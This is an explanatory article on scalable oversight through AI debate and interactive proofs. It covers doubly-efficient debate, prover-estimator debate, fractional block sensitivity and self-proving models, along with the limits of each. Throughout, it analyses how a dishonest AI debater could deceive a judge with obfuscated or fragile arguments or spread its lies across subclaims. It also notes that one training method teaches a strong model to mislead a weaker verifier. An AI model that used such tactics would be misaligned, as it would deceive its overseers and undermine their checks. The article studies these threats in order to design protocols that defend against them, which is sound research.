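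For debaters limited to polynomial time, this reduces the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA. MA is like NP, except that the proof checker may use random numbers and can occasionally be wrong. This is a large loss, since a judge can already handle NP with a single agent that supplies a proof, though an opponent can still save the judge most of the work of checking the proof.

The loss also matters outside complexity theory. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and long experience may be why they trust those concepts. A debater that has learned such concepts may know the answer but be unable to find the error in an opponent's argument made in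 a layperson's terms.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023; ICML 2024) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a set of instructions, possibly in ordinary language, that takes T steps to carry out. Some of these steps are yes-or-no questions to an oracle that represents human judgement and answers in a single step. The proof treats the oracle as a black box, so it doesn't need to explain how people reach their judgements.

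To consult the oracle, the judge asks an actual person, whereas the agents predict what a person would say. The model assumes that the agents can predict this accurately, but not that they will report their predictions honestly.

The protocol is *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need little more computing than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of questions the judge asks people should not grow with T. The liar may use unlimited computing power.

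The simplest version adds human judgement to the cross-examination protocol and assumes that everyone would give the same answer to a given question. Alice includes her predictions of the oracle's answers in her transcript, and the judge can check the step Bob names by asking a person at most one question.

An obfuscated argument cannot beat an honest Bob here. He carries out the instructions himself and compares his transcript with Alice's line by line. Every line before the first difference is correct, so Alice's line at that point doesn't follow from the earlier ones. An honest Alice likewise has to carry out the instructions only once. An honest debater therefore does O(T log T) work, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of the current position.

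Competition is important to this result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about verifying a single agent's proof are false in general when the computation can consult a black-box oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed single-agent protocols for such computations.

### Checking a contract

The paper's motivating example is a model that drafts laws or contracts. Every passage in such a document matters, and the paper cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. But a developer can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example.

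Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, and each raises one question that a lawyer can answer from a page of text, such as whether the passage conflicts with a definition it relies on. Alice writes out every question with the relevant text and her answer. Bob reads them all and picks one for a lawyer to check. The lawyer then reads one page instead of 10,000, and would still read only one if the contract were ten times as long.

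The debate saves much of the judge's time only if each question put to a person is short, because the judge's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question. If a lawyer could assess a clause only by reading the whole contract, l would be the length of the contract, and the debate would save little time.

People answer the judge's questions only during training. Once the model is in use, the two agents still debate, but no person checks anything. The developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, and so relies entirely on Bob to object when he should.

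### When people give different answers

Lawyers often disagree, so the paper's main theorem treats each answer as random, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person. This brings back a problem from the 2018 paper, in which a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit herself.

The new protocol stops her from doing so. Suppose two agents are reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and have been told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice predicts that 75% of people would say a particular study has such a flaw. Each debater then independently picks a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is at most 0.75, the transcript records that the study has a flaw. If either debater picks at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other picks.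 Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's percentage. The judge then polls people on that question, and Alice wins if the poll comes close enough to her figure.

A poll can't detect very small errors, so Alice could shift every percentage slightly in her favour. Over a long computation, these errors could add up and change the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of every oracle answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result changes by at most K × ε.

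Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. If each person's probability of saying yes changes by one percentage point, the expected share of yes answers changes by at most one point. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even can be far more sensitive to small changes. If exactly 500 people are certain to say yes and the rest are certain to say no, the number is even. But if each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the number is almost exactly as likely to be odd as even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that computations this sensitive are hardly worth carrying out on human judgements, which always contain some error.

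The table compares the two versions of the protocol.

| | Everyone gives the same answer | Answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the computation | None beyond T steps | K-Lipschitz |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Questions to people | At most one | O(K²) |
| Chance that the honest side wins | 100% | At least 60% |

Any computation of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but with K that large, the judge would need on the order of T² answers, more than it takes to check every step once. The number of answers grows as K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. For a million steps, K must be well below 1,000.

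The theorem promises that the number of questions will not grow with T, but that number can still be huge. With the constants in the paper, a judge who has to settle a disputed percentage when K is 1 polls

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

people. A tighter proof would presumably need far fewer, and the version that the researchers formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs, uses different constants. A single debate also favours the honest side only 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 70 debates would raise this above 95%. The paper's summary, that a constant amount of human judgement is enough, is correct, but nobody could run the protocol with these numbers.

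### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate covers problems that can be settled by an argument that the honest agent can write out in full and that people could check in full, given enough time. Alice can propose a plan and justify it herself instead of following instructions from a person, and the guarantee covers her plan as long as extensive human checking could have confirmed the justification.

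This leaves out conclusions that an agent reaches by shortcuts people can't follow. A shortcut is itself a computation, so people could in theory check a longer version of it, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, notes that the longer version may be far too long. If the number of steps were raised to the hundredth power, a ten-step shortcut would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule step by step, the model would need a record of how well the rule worked on each part of its training data, and it won't have kept one.

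Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same point in 2025 with an example from software. Under doubly-efficient debate, an agent that writes a program must also document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A recursive debate would require much less writing because it expands only the disputed part. Suppose Alice's shortcut takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of 2,000.

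But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Alice can write 1,000 steps that neither agent knows how to settle and make up the answers so that exactly one is wrong. Bob may then have to expand all 1,000 steps to find the wrong answer, which again takes a million steps.

The post proposed a way to catch this kind of liar. If Alice claims to know which ranges contain no factor of a number, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy bluffs, Bob can prove it wrong because he knows the factors. This works only if Bob can create questions whose answers he secretly knows and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones. For some problems, creating even one such question is infeasible. A reader objected that the copy could say it didn't know. The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if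 the two questions were similarly hard, and that the researchers didn't know how to state such a condition usefully.

Barnes and Christiano had identified one kind of long argument that debaters might still be able to check, in which the conclusion holds unless many of the steps are wrong. If a false conclusion needed 100 false steps out of 1,024, Bob could pick 30 steps at random, without knowing where the flaws were, and have a 95% chance of picking at least one false step.

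## Decompositions that survive small errors

Since 2025, theorists have designed two protocols that require Alice to give arguments that hold up even if a few steps are wrong. She still splits a claim into subclaims, and the debaters still pursue only one of them, but Bob no longer has to know where the flaw is.

### Stability

Suppose 13 trials have tested a drug, and Alice claims that most of them were sound and found it effective. She makes one subclaim about each trial, and eight of the 13 subclaims are true. If one of those eight trials proved to be flawed, her conclusion would still hold, because seven is a majority of 13, but a second flawed trial would overturn it.

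Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who use a similar example, measure this with a number ρ (rho). A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In the drug example, the worst case is that errors come in pairs, because a single error changes nothing. If a random pair of the eight trials is wrong 4% of the time, each trial is wrong 1% of the time and the conclusion is wrong 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. If Alice needed all 13 trials to support her, a single error would make the conclusion wrong, so a 1% chance of error in each trial could add up to a 13% chance of a wrong conclusion, and ρ would be 13.

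This definition comes from the corrected version of the paper, from July 2026. The definition in the original June 2025 version led to an error in the main theorem.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in that paper is *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, splits claims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers whether the main claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability Bob gives her answer.
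2. Alice announces whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Software works out what these probabilities imply for the claim Alice has just split. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice announced, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
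5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. After the last split, Alice announces a direction once more and the judge answers the remaining question. Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the judge's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when the judge answers.

A small example shows how this deals with obfuscation. Suppose Alice splits a claim once, into four subclaims that must all be true, so ρ is 4 and the successive stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The claim is false because one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% probability. He then gives each subclaim 75% and adds that exactly one of them is false. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. If she picks a subclaim and says 75% is too low, she gains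 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so her average gain is zero, as it is if she says 75% is too high.

Now suppose all four subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob lies by giving the same figures. She picks any subclaim, announces that 75% is too low and gains 0.25 every time. If Bob drops the lie halfway and gives every subclaim 100%, his figures no longer match his earlier 0%, and at a stake of 1/4 he also loses 0.25. If he had been honest from the start, he would have lost only the initial 1/16. Bob's estimates can therefore keep Alice from gaining when she is bluffing, but not when she knows her argument is right.

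The stakes have to grow because Bob can spread a lie over many subclaims. Here he turned an error of 100 percentage points in the main claim into errors of 25 points in its parts. In a ρ-stable decomposition, each split can shrink his largest error by at most a factor of ρ, and the higher stakes offset this. If ρ were much larger than the protocol allowed for, Bob could shrink his errors faster than the stakes grew, and he would gain by lying.

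### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved

The completeness result requires that Alice's decomposition be ρ-stable and that she be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. On questions that meet both conditions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average in a debate with d splits, against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

The soundness result doesn't need stability. For every strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

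(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob uses enough computing power. This holds even when Alice's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions therefore earns little more than 80% of what an always-honest Alice would be sure of.

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. They look for a test, built from Alice's abilities, that distinguishes his estimates from the truth on average, and they shift his estimates to defeat that test. They show that after a limited number of corrections no such test remains, so Alice cannot gain from Bob's errors. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. In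 *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a Bob with a 1-billion-parameter model and did not get truthful reasoning, although a result from a model that small is weak evidence about larger ones.

Bob's estimates are accurate only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still profit from a lie on a particular question. Her reward there is only loosely related to whether she was right. Bob's strategy in the proof also depends on Alice's, so he may need a new one if she changes hers. This kind of solution is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

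Their result about this equilibrium has demanding conditions. If each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most a fraction η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. To guarantee 95% with ρ = 4 and d = 5 splits, each condition may fail on only about one question in 410,000. The size of Bob's strategy grows in proportion to 1/η² and to 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per split. In this case the first factor is about 170 billion. The second is 4,096 with four subclaims and has 90 digits with 99. The paper's claim that Bob needs computing power "comparable" to Alice's is therefore true only in a theoretical sense, although these are upper bounds and a real Bob might need far less.

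As in the 2018 proposal, Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the protocol, Irving explained that the theory assumes this by giving both debaters the same set of heuristics.

### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a protocol that gives Bob a simpler job:

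1. Alice answers whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Under a rule that everyone has accepted in advance, these answers must imply her answer to the claim, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debaters return to step 2 with that subclaim.
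5. After d splits, the judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

In their example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The agreed rule is that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers in the field are both correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice names 66 of them as correct and supportive. If most of the 99 don't qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a subclaim he picks at random has a better than one-in-four chance of being false.

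If Alice names only 50 papers, a single false subclaim is enough to mislead the judge. Bob has a 2% chance of finding it by checking one paper at random, and he may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, he can skip this search and object that her conclusion depends too much on each paper.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The number Bob calculates in step 3 is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the rule at Alice's answers. A set of answers is a *sensitive block* if changing all of them at once changes the conclusion. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

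Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that this allows:

ρ = max Σ w(B), subject to Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every subclaim i.

Alice can use the weights to hide a lie. Suppose she picks a block of answers to falsify at random, choosing block B with probability w(B)/ρ. Each subclaim is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, and no other way of choosing the block would bring that probability below 1/ρ for every subclaim.

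Bob solves the opposite problem. He gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) of zero or more, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the overall total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ t(i), subject to Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B, for every sensitive block B.

Both problems are *linear programs*, which maximise or minimise a sum under constraints that are also sums. The two answers are equal by a standard theorem. Bob then picks subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ.

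This works because, if Alice's conclusion is false, some of her answers must be false, and correcting all of them would change the conclusion. Her false answers therefore form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

When Alice names 66 papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17 and the rest zero, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use fractions of the whole literature instead. Alice claims two-thirds of the literature, and at least one-sixth of the literature must be misreported for the majority to be false, so Bob's chance is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 and ρ is 4. When Alice names only 50 papers, every weight is 1 and ρ is 50.

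Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. But their definition measures ρ at the true answers, which Bob may not know. Li and colleagues measure it at the answers Alice has given, so Bob has the information he needs to calculate it.

### Five rounds of debate

Whenever Bob selects a false answer, Alice has to defend it in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that the judge faces a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4, the chance of catching a lie after five rounds is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

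A single run of the debate has only a small chance of catching a false claim, but an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Repeating the debate 3,067 times catches a false claim with at least 95% probability. Checking the whole tree of subclaims would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions.

The saving depends on how large a majority Alice can claim. The table assumes she claims the same number of supporting papers, or similar subclaims, in each of the five rounds.

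| Subclaims that Alice says support her, out of 99 | False ones needed to mislead | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| 58 | 9 | 6.4 | about 11,100 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 30 |
| 99, when the rule requires all of them | 1 | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

Having eight papers more than a bare majority reduces the work by a factor of almost 30,000. The developer chooses the limit on ρ in advance. A higher limit lets Alice use more delicate arguments, but the debate has to run more often to catch a liar.

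The theorem holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average. Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's, since he solves his linear program and picks at random whatever she does. Li and colleagues call honest play a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. That is slightly too strong for Bob, because in a single run he could do much better if he happened to know which answers were false and went straight to them. After enough runs, though, random picking wins almost every time, so he would gain little from knowing. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training experiments.

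Bob's linear program can be hard to solve because it has a constraint for every sensitive block, and with 99 subclaims there can be more than 10²⁹ blocks. Under majority rule this doesn't matter, because all the papers Alice names have the same role and Bob can give them equal weights. Under a more complicated rule, he might be unable to solve the program.

The theorem also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim, and that people can easily verify this. If a whole field has made the same mistake, Alice can honestly show that most papers support an unjustified assumption. The debate would then reach the wrong conclusion even though every subclaim was true.

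### Why a better protocol must look inside the judge

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a *black box*, something the agents and the judge can learn about only by asking it questions. They make the checker's task as easy as they can. Bob is honest and works with the judge, the two of them see Alice's whole tree of subclaims, and they choose each question in the light of earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and they ask at most m questions, then the probability that they accept a true claim can exceed the probability that they accept a suitably chosen false one by at most

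m / ρᵈ.

Being right 95% of the time in both cases requires at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, which is 922 for ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds. The protocol asks only about three times as many, one at the end of each of its 3,067 runs.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, Alice's claim is true, and Bob and the judge ask their m questions. Because sensitivity multiplies from one level of the tree to the next, there is always a set of final questions whose answers, if flipped, would reverse the main claim. Bob and the judge have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking any of them. In the second world, people flip their answers to only those questions. Alice's claim is now false, but she can argue just as she did before, and Bob and the judge can't tell the two worlds apart unless they ask a question in the set.

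The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though the judge there can decide the dispute with a single question. Bob prepares for that question by predicting how people would answer all the others, and his predictions count toward the bound. For a tree with 9.5 billion final questions, he would have to make 9.5 billion predictions.

The second world exists only because a black box may contain any pattern of answers. If the answers had some structure, it might be impossible to change only a few of them. If they were numbers on a straight line, for example, anyone who changed one and kept the line straight would have to change all the others except at most one, and a few random checks would probably expose the change. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a more general form of this idea. When the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the paper's protocol needs one question to the oracle, however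 fragile the computation is, provided the liar has limited computing power.

Nobody has shown that human judgement has a structure like this. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for opening the black box could work on people, because those methods require reading the code that produces the judgements. They hope that a milder departure from the black-box model might be enough. Their proof lets Alice use any strategy, so they also suggest that a protocol might exploit the limits on her computing power.

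With a learned judge, the developer has a complete record of the calculations that produce each verdict. A protocol could in principle use that record, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a large language model. Even if someone worked this out, the protocol would guarantee only that the verdict matches what the model would have decided with more time. Developers would still have to measure whether the model's judgements agree with people's.

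### True arguments that are fragile

Many true arguments depend on every step. One false step invalidates a 99-step mathematical proof, so its ρ is 99. With a limit of 4, an honest Alice who presents such a proof loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can fail to establish a claim even when both debaters know it is true.

Barnes, who had described the obfuscation problem in 2020, made this point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought it was still hard to tell long, fragile but honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She also thought that any argument in which errors accumulate was ruled out, which was a fair reading of the original definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, such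 an argument is allowed if the limit on ρ is high enough, but checking it takes as much work as searching the whole tree.

When Alice defends a true claim but loses because her argument is fragile, the judge learns nothing about whether the claim is true. She could not have won reliably by arguing for the opposite, false answer either, because Bob would have caught her in some of the runs. The judge should conclude that the debate has not settled the question. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. This distinction is sound for the verdict itself, but developers may turn to less safe methods for the questions that debate leaves open.

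One reply is that the limit on ρ mostly excludes arguments that nobody should have trusted, because a fragile argument is poor evidence when its steps depend on human judgement. If people judge each of 99 steps correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get all 99 right only 37% of the time. The same reasoning supported the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, and *How to Avoid Debate* uses it to defend its own version of stability.

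This reply doesn't cover mathematics, where a careful reader can be almost certain of each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to prove all mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that a computer can check every step, and to debate only the subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that every important problem falls into one of these two groups.

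The 10,000-passage contract from the work on doubly-efficient debate is neither robust to small errors nor checkable in Lean. One bad passage can ruin it, so ρ is 10,000, and a lawyer has to judge whether a passage is bad. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the contract because it is short enough for Alice to argue in full. None of these protocols can handle a fragile argument that is too long to write out and too informal for Lean.

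Another reply is to strengthen fragile arguments with more evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that if the basic claims in an argument have enough independent evidence behind them, the argument has a stable version. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by taking majority votes. If 13 independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 10,000 times. But if all 13 rely on the same faulty dataset, they are wrong together, and the majority is no more reliable than any one of them. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish this by other means. A mistake here does affect safety, because the judge may accept a false conclusion.

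Irving pointed out in the same discussion that rewriting an argument in an error-correcting code, which would also seem to create the necessary redundancy, helps only if Alice can answer the new subclaims the code produces. She may know that each step of her original argument is true but not know how to answer those subclaims.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters understand it well enough to find any flaw in it, but nobody has found such a protocol. The proof behind the quick primality test is one such argument.

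How much the objection matters depends on how often true claims have only fragile arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thinks such claims are easy to find but may be rare. In one example, which she credits to Christiano, a model has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no short, sturdy argument for the translation. Barnes also acknowledges that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

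Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, proposed a way to find out. Two debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see it. They wouldn't dispute the proof's correctness, and a dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to explain why its proof is the natural one for a textbook, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

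## Requiring a checkable proof from a single agent

Debate protects the judge only if one of the two agents is honest and can find the other's mistakes. In an *interactive proof*, the judge asks a single agent a series of questions and checks the answers. The questions are chosen so that a false claim will probably fail at least one check, however the agent answers. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. They called the agent the *prover* and the judge the *verifier*, and their verifier was a program that carried out every check without error.

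### Repeating a check

Suppose Alice has multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Redoing the work by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, but a test devised by Freivalds takes about three million. The judge tosses a coin 1,000 times to get a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the final result with C multiplied by r.

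The two results always match if C is right, and differ for at least half of all possible lists if C is wrong. For example, if the entry in row 4, column 7 is wrong, we can pair up the lists that are identical except in position 7. Switching that position changes the gap between the two results in row 4 by the size of the error, so the results must differ for at least one list in each pair.

A false product therefore passes one check at most half the time. It passes twenty checks in a row with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the twenty checks together take only 6% of the work of multiplying the tables.

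The judge can multiply the probabilities like this only if the coin tosses are fresh each time and Alice can't predict them. If the judge reuses one list, the last nineteen checks add nothing. If Alice knows the lists in advance, she can build a wrong C that passes all of them. Each check must have at least a 50% chance of catching a false claim, given everything that has happened so far, but the checks don't have to be strictly independent. Twenty verdicts from a learned judge don't meet this condition, because an argument that exploits a flaw in the judge may well succeed all twenty times.

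*iSMC* (2026), a paper on a program that certifies its own results, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier makes random choices. If Alice could predict every question, she could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the judge would just be checking a written proof.

### The ledger without Bob

In theory, one agent can prove as much to a polynomial-time judge as two agents can by debating. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, credits Shamir with the 1992 proof that interactive proofs cover every question in PSPACE. In the *sumcheck protocol*, a standard method in this field, random choices replace the second agent.

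A ledger has two rows, one containing 3 and 5 and the other 2 and 7. The total is 17, but Alice claims 19. If the rows are numbered 0 and 1, their totals are 8 and 9, so the total of row x is 8 + x. To support her claim, Alice has to state a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 19, such as 8 + 3x. In a debate, Bob would point to row 1. Without Bob, the judge doesn't know which row is wrong, so it picks a random whole number x from one to a million, which is almost certainly not the number of a real row. If x is 5, Alice's line gives 23 and the true line gives 13. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance that the judge picks a value where Alice's line is right is at most one in a million.

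Extending the columns in the same way gives the imaginary row 5 the entries −2 and 15. Alice now has to defend 23 as their sum, and the judge repeats the step across the columns. This leaves a claim about one number, which the judge works out directly. With 1,024 entries, the protocol takes ten steps, and the chance that the judge accepts a false total is at most ten in a million. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in Isabelle, a program that, like Lean, checks mathematical proofs.

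However, the last number depends on all 1,024 entries, so the judge must read the whole ledger to calculate it. With Bob's help, the judge read only one entry. Sumcheck saves work when the numbers come from a short formula that the judge can evaluate at any point. For example, it can prove how many of the roughly 10³⁰ ways of setting 100 true-or-false variables satisfy a logical formula. For an ordinary list of facts, the judge does less work with the help of an opponent.

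### Self-proving models

The matrix test relies on a fact about arithmetic, so it doesn't matter how Alice was trained or whether she is lying or has miscalculated. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle by training what they call *self-proving* models. A person writes a verifier for one kind of question and proves it sound. The model then learns to give each answer with a proof that this verifier accepts.

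Their test case was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the model can prove this by supplying the numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so it can't be larger than 18. A model that answers 9 can't supply a proof, however capable it is, because every combination of this kind is a multiple of 18.

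Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier would have rejected any wrong answer from any of these models, or from a model trained to deceive it. Training affected only how often the model could prove a right answer, and it can't lead to judge hacking because this verifier never rewards a wrong answer. Learning from rewards alone was slow, though. The improvement in the third row took four million training steps, while 100,000 were enough for the model that saw intermediate steps.

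A failed proof is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the second row, about 988 answers in 1,000 were right but only 603 came with a valid proof, so about 385 of the 397 the verifier rejected were correct. Soundness holds for every question, but the 60.3% is an average over many. A user with one important question can therefore rely on an answer the verifier accepts, but may be left without a usable answer.

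The method also requires someone to define what counts as a correct answer precisely enough to write the verifier. In these experiments, each skill needed its own verifier and its own model.

### Verifiers that learn

In *prover-verifier games*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, the prover and verifier are both neural networks, and the verifier learns from labelled examples which messages to accept. In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that a solution of this game need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

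Their own game allows several rounds and scores the verifier on its worst case instead of its average. The verifier commits to a strategy first, so that strategy has to withstand whichever prover is best at fooling it. They proved that the approximate Stackelberg equilibria under this order of play are exactly the valid interactive proofs.

The theorem doesn't show that a trained verifier has reached such an equilibrium. Training usually reduces average error on a finite set of examples, and Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this gives good worst-case performance only when the problem is regular enough. In their main experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini decided whether a Python program met its description. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training with the prover, the verifier's accuracy was around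 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from a badly trained baseline, because the solo verifier improved a great deal when Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true label during training.

The results were more encouraging for weak judges in a smaller experiment, where the task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure. The prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could learn what to ask. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on the original game and found that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

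These results are measurements of learned judges and share the limits of such measurements. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and point out that it trains a powerful system, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which leaves the verifier untrained, also claims no formal soundness or completeness, because an ordinary language model acting as verifier may reject sound steps or miss flaws when a subject is near the limit of the model's ability.

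### People who make mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a human verifier who runs prescribed checks but sometimes gets them wrong. They aim for *verifiability without transparency*, where a person can decide whether to accept a model's claim without seeing inside the model or learning how it reached its answer.

The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. Each check then needs three numbers:

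- q, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model answers;
- c, the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly;
- a, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate response.

A false claim passes such a check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this figure each time the model passes a check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then has at most a δ chance of accepting a false claim, however the model adapts its answers. If n checks are enough to reach the threshold and the numbers are the same for each, a true claim from an honest model has at least a (ac)ⁿ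 chance of being accepted. Each extra check adds protection against false claims, but it also gives the person and the model another chance to make a mistake that gets a true claim rejected.

In one example, the person can either multiply two tables directly or spend the same effort on five Freivalds checks. Direct multiplication is an exact method, but the person carries it out correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the bound on accepting a false product is 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five random checks lower that bound to 3.3%, and a true product passes them at least 91.1% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets and do better than the checks on true products.

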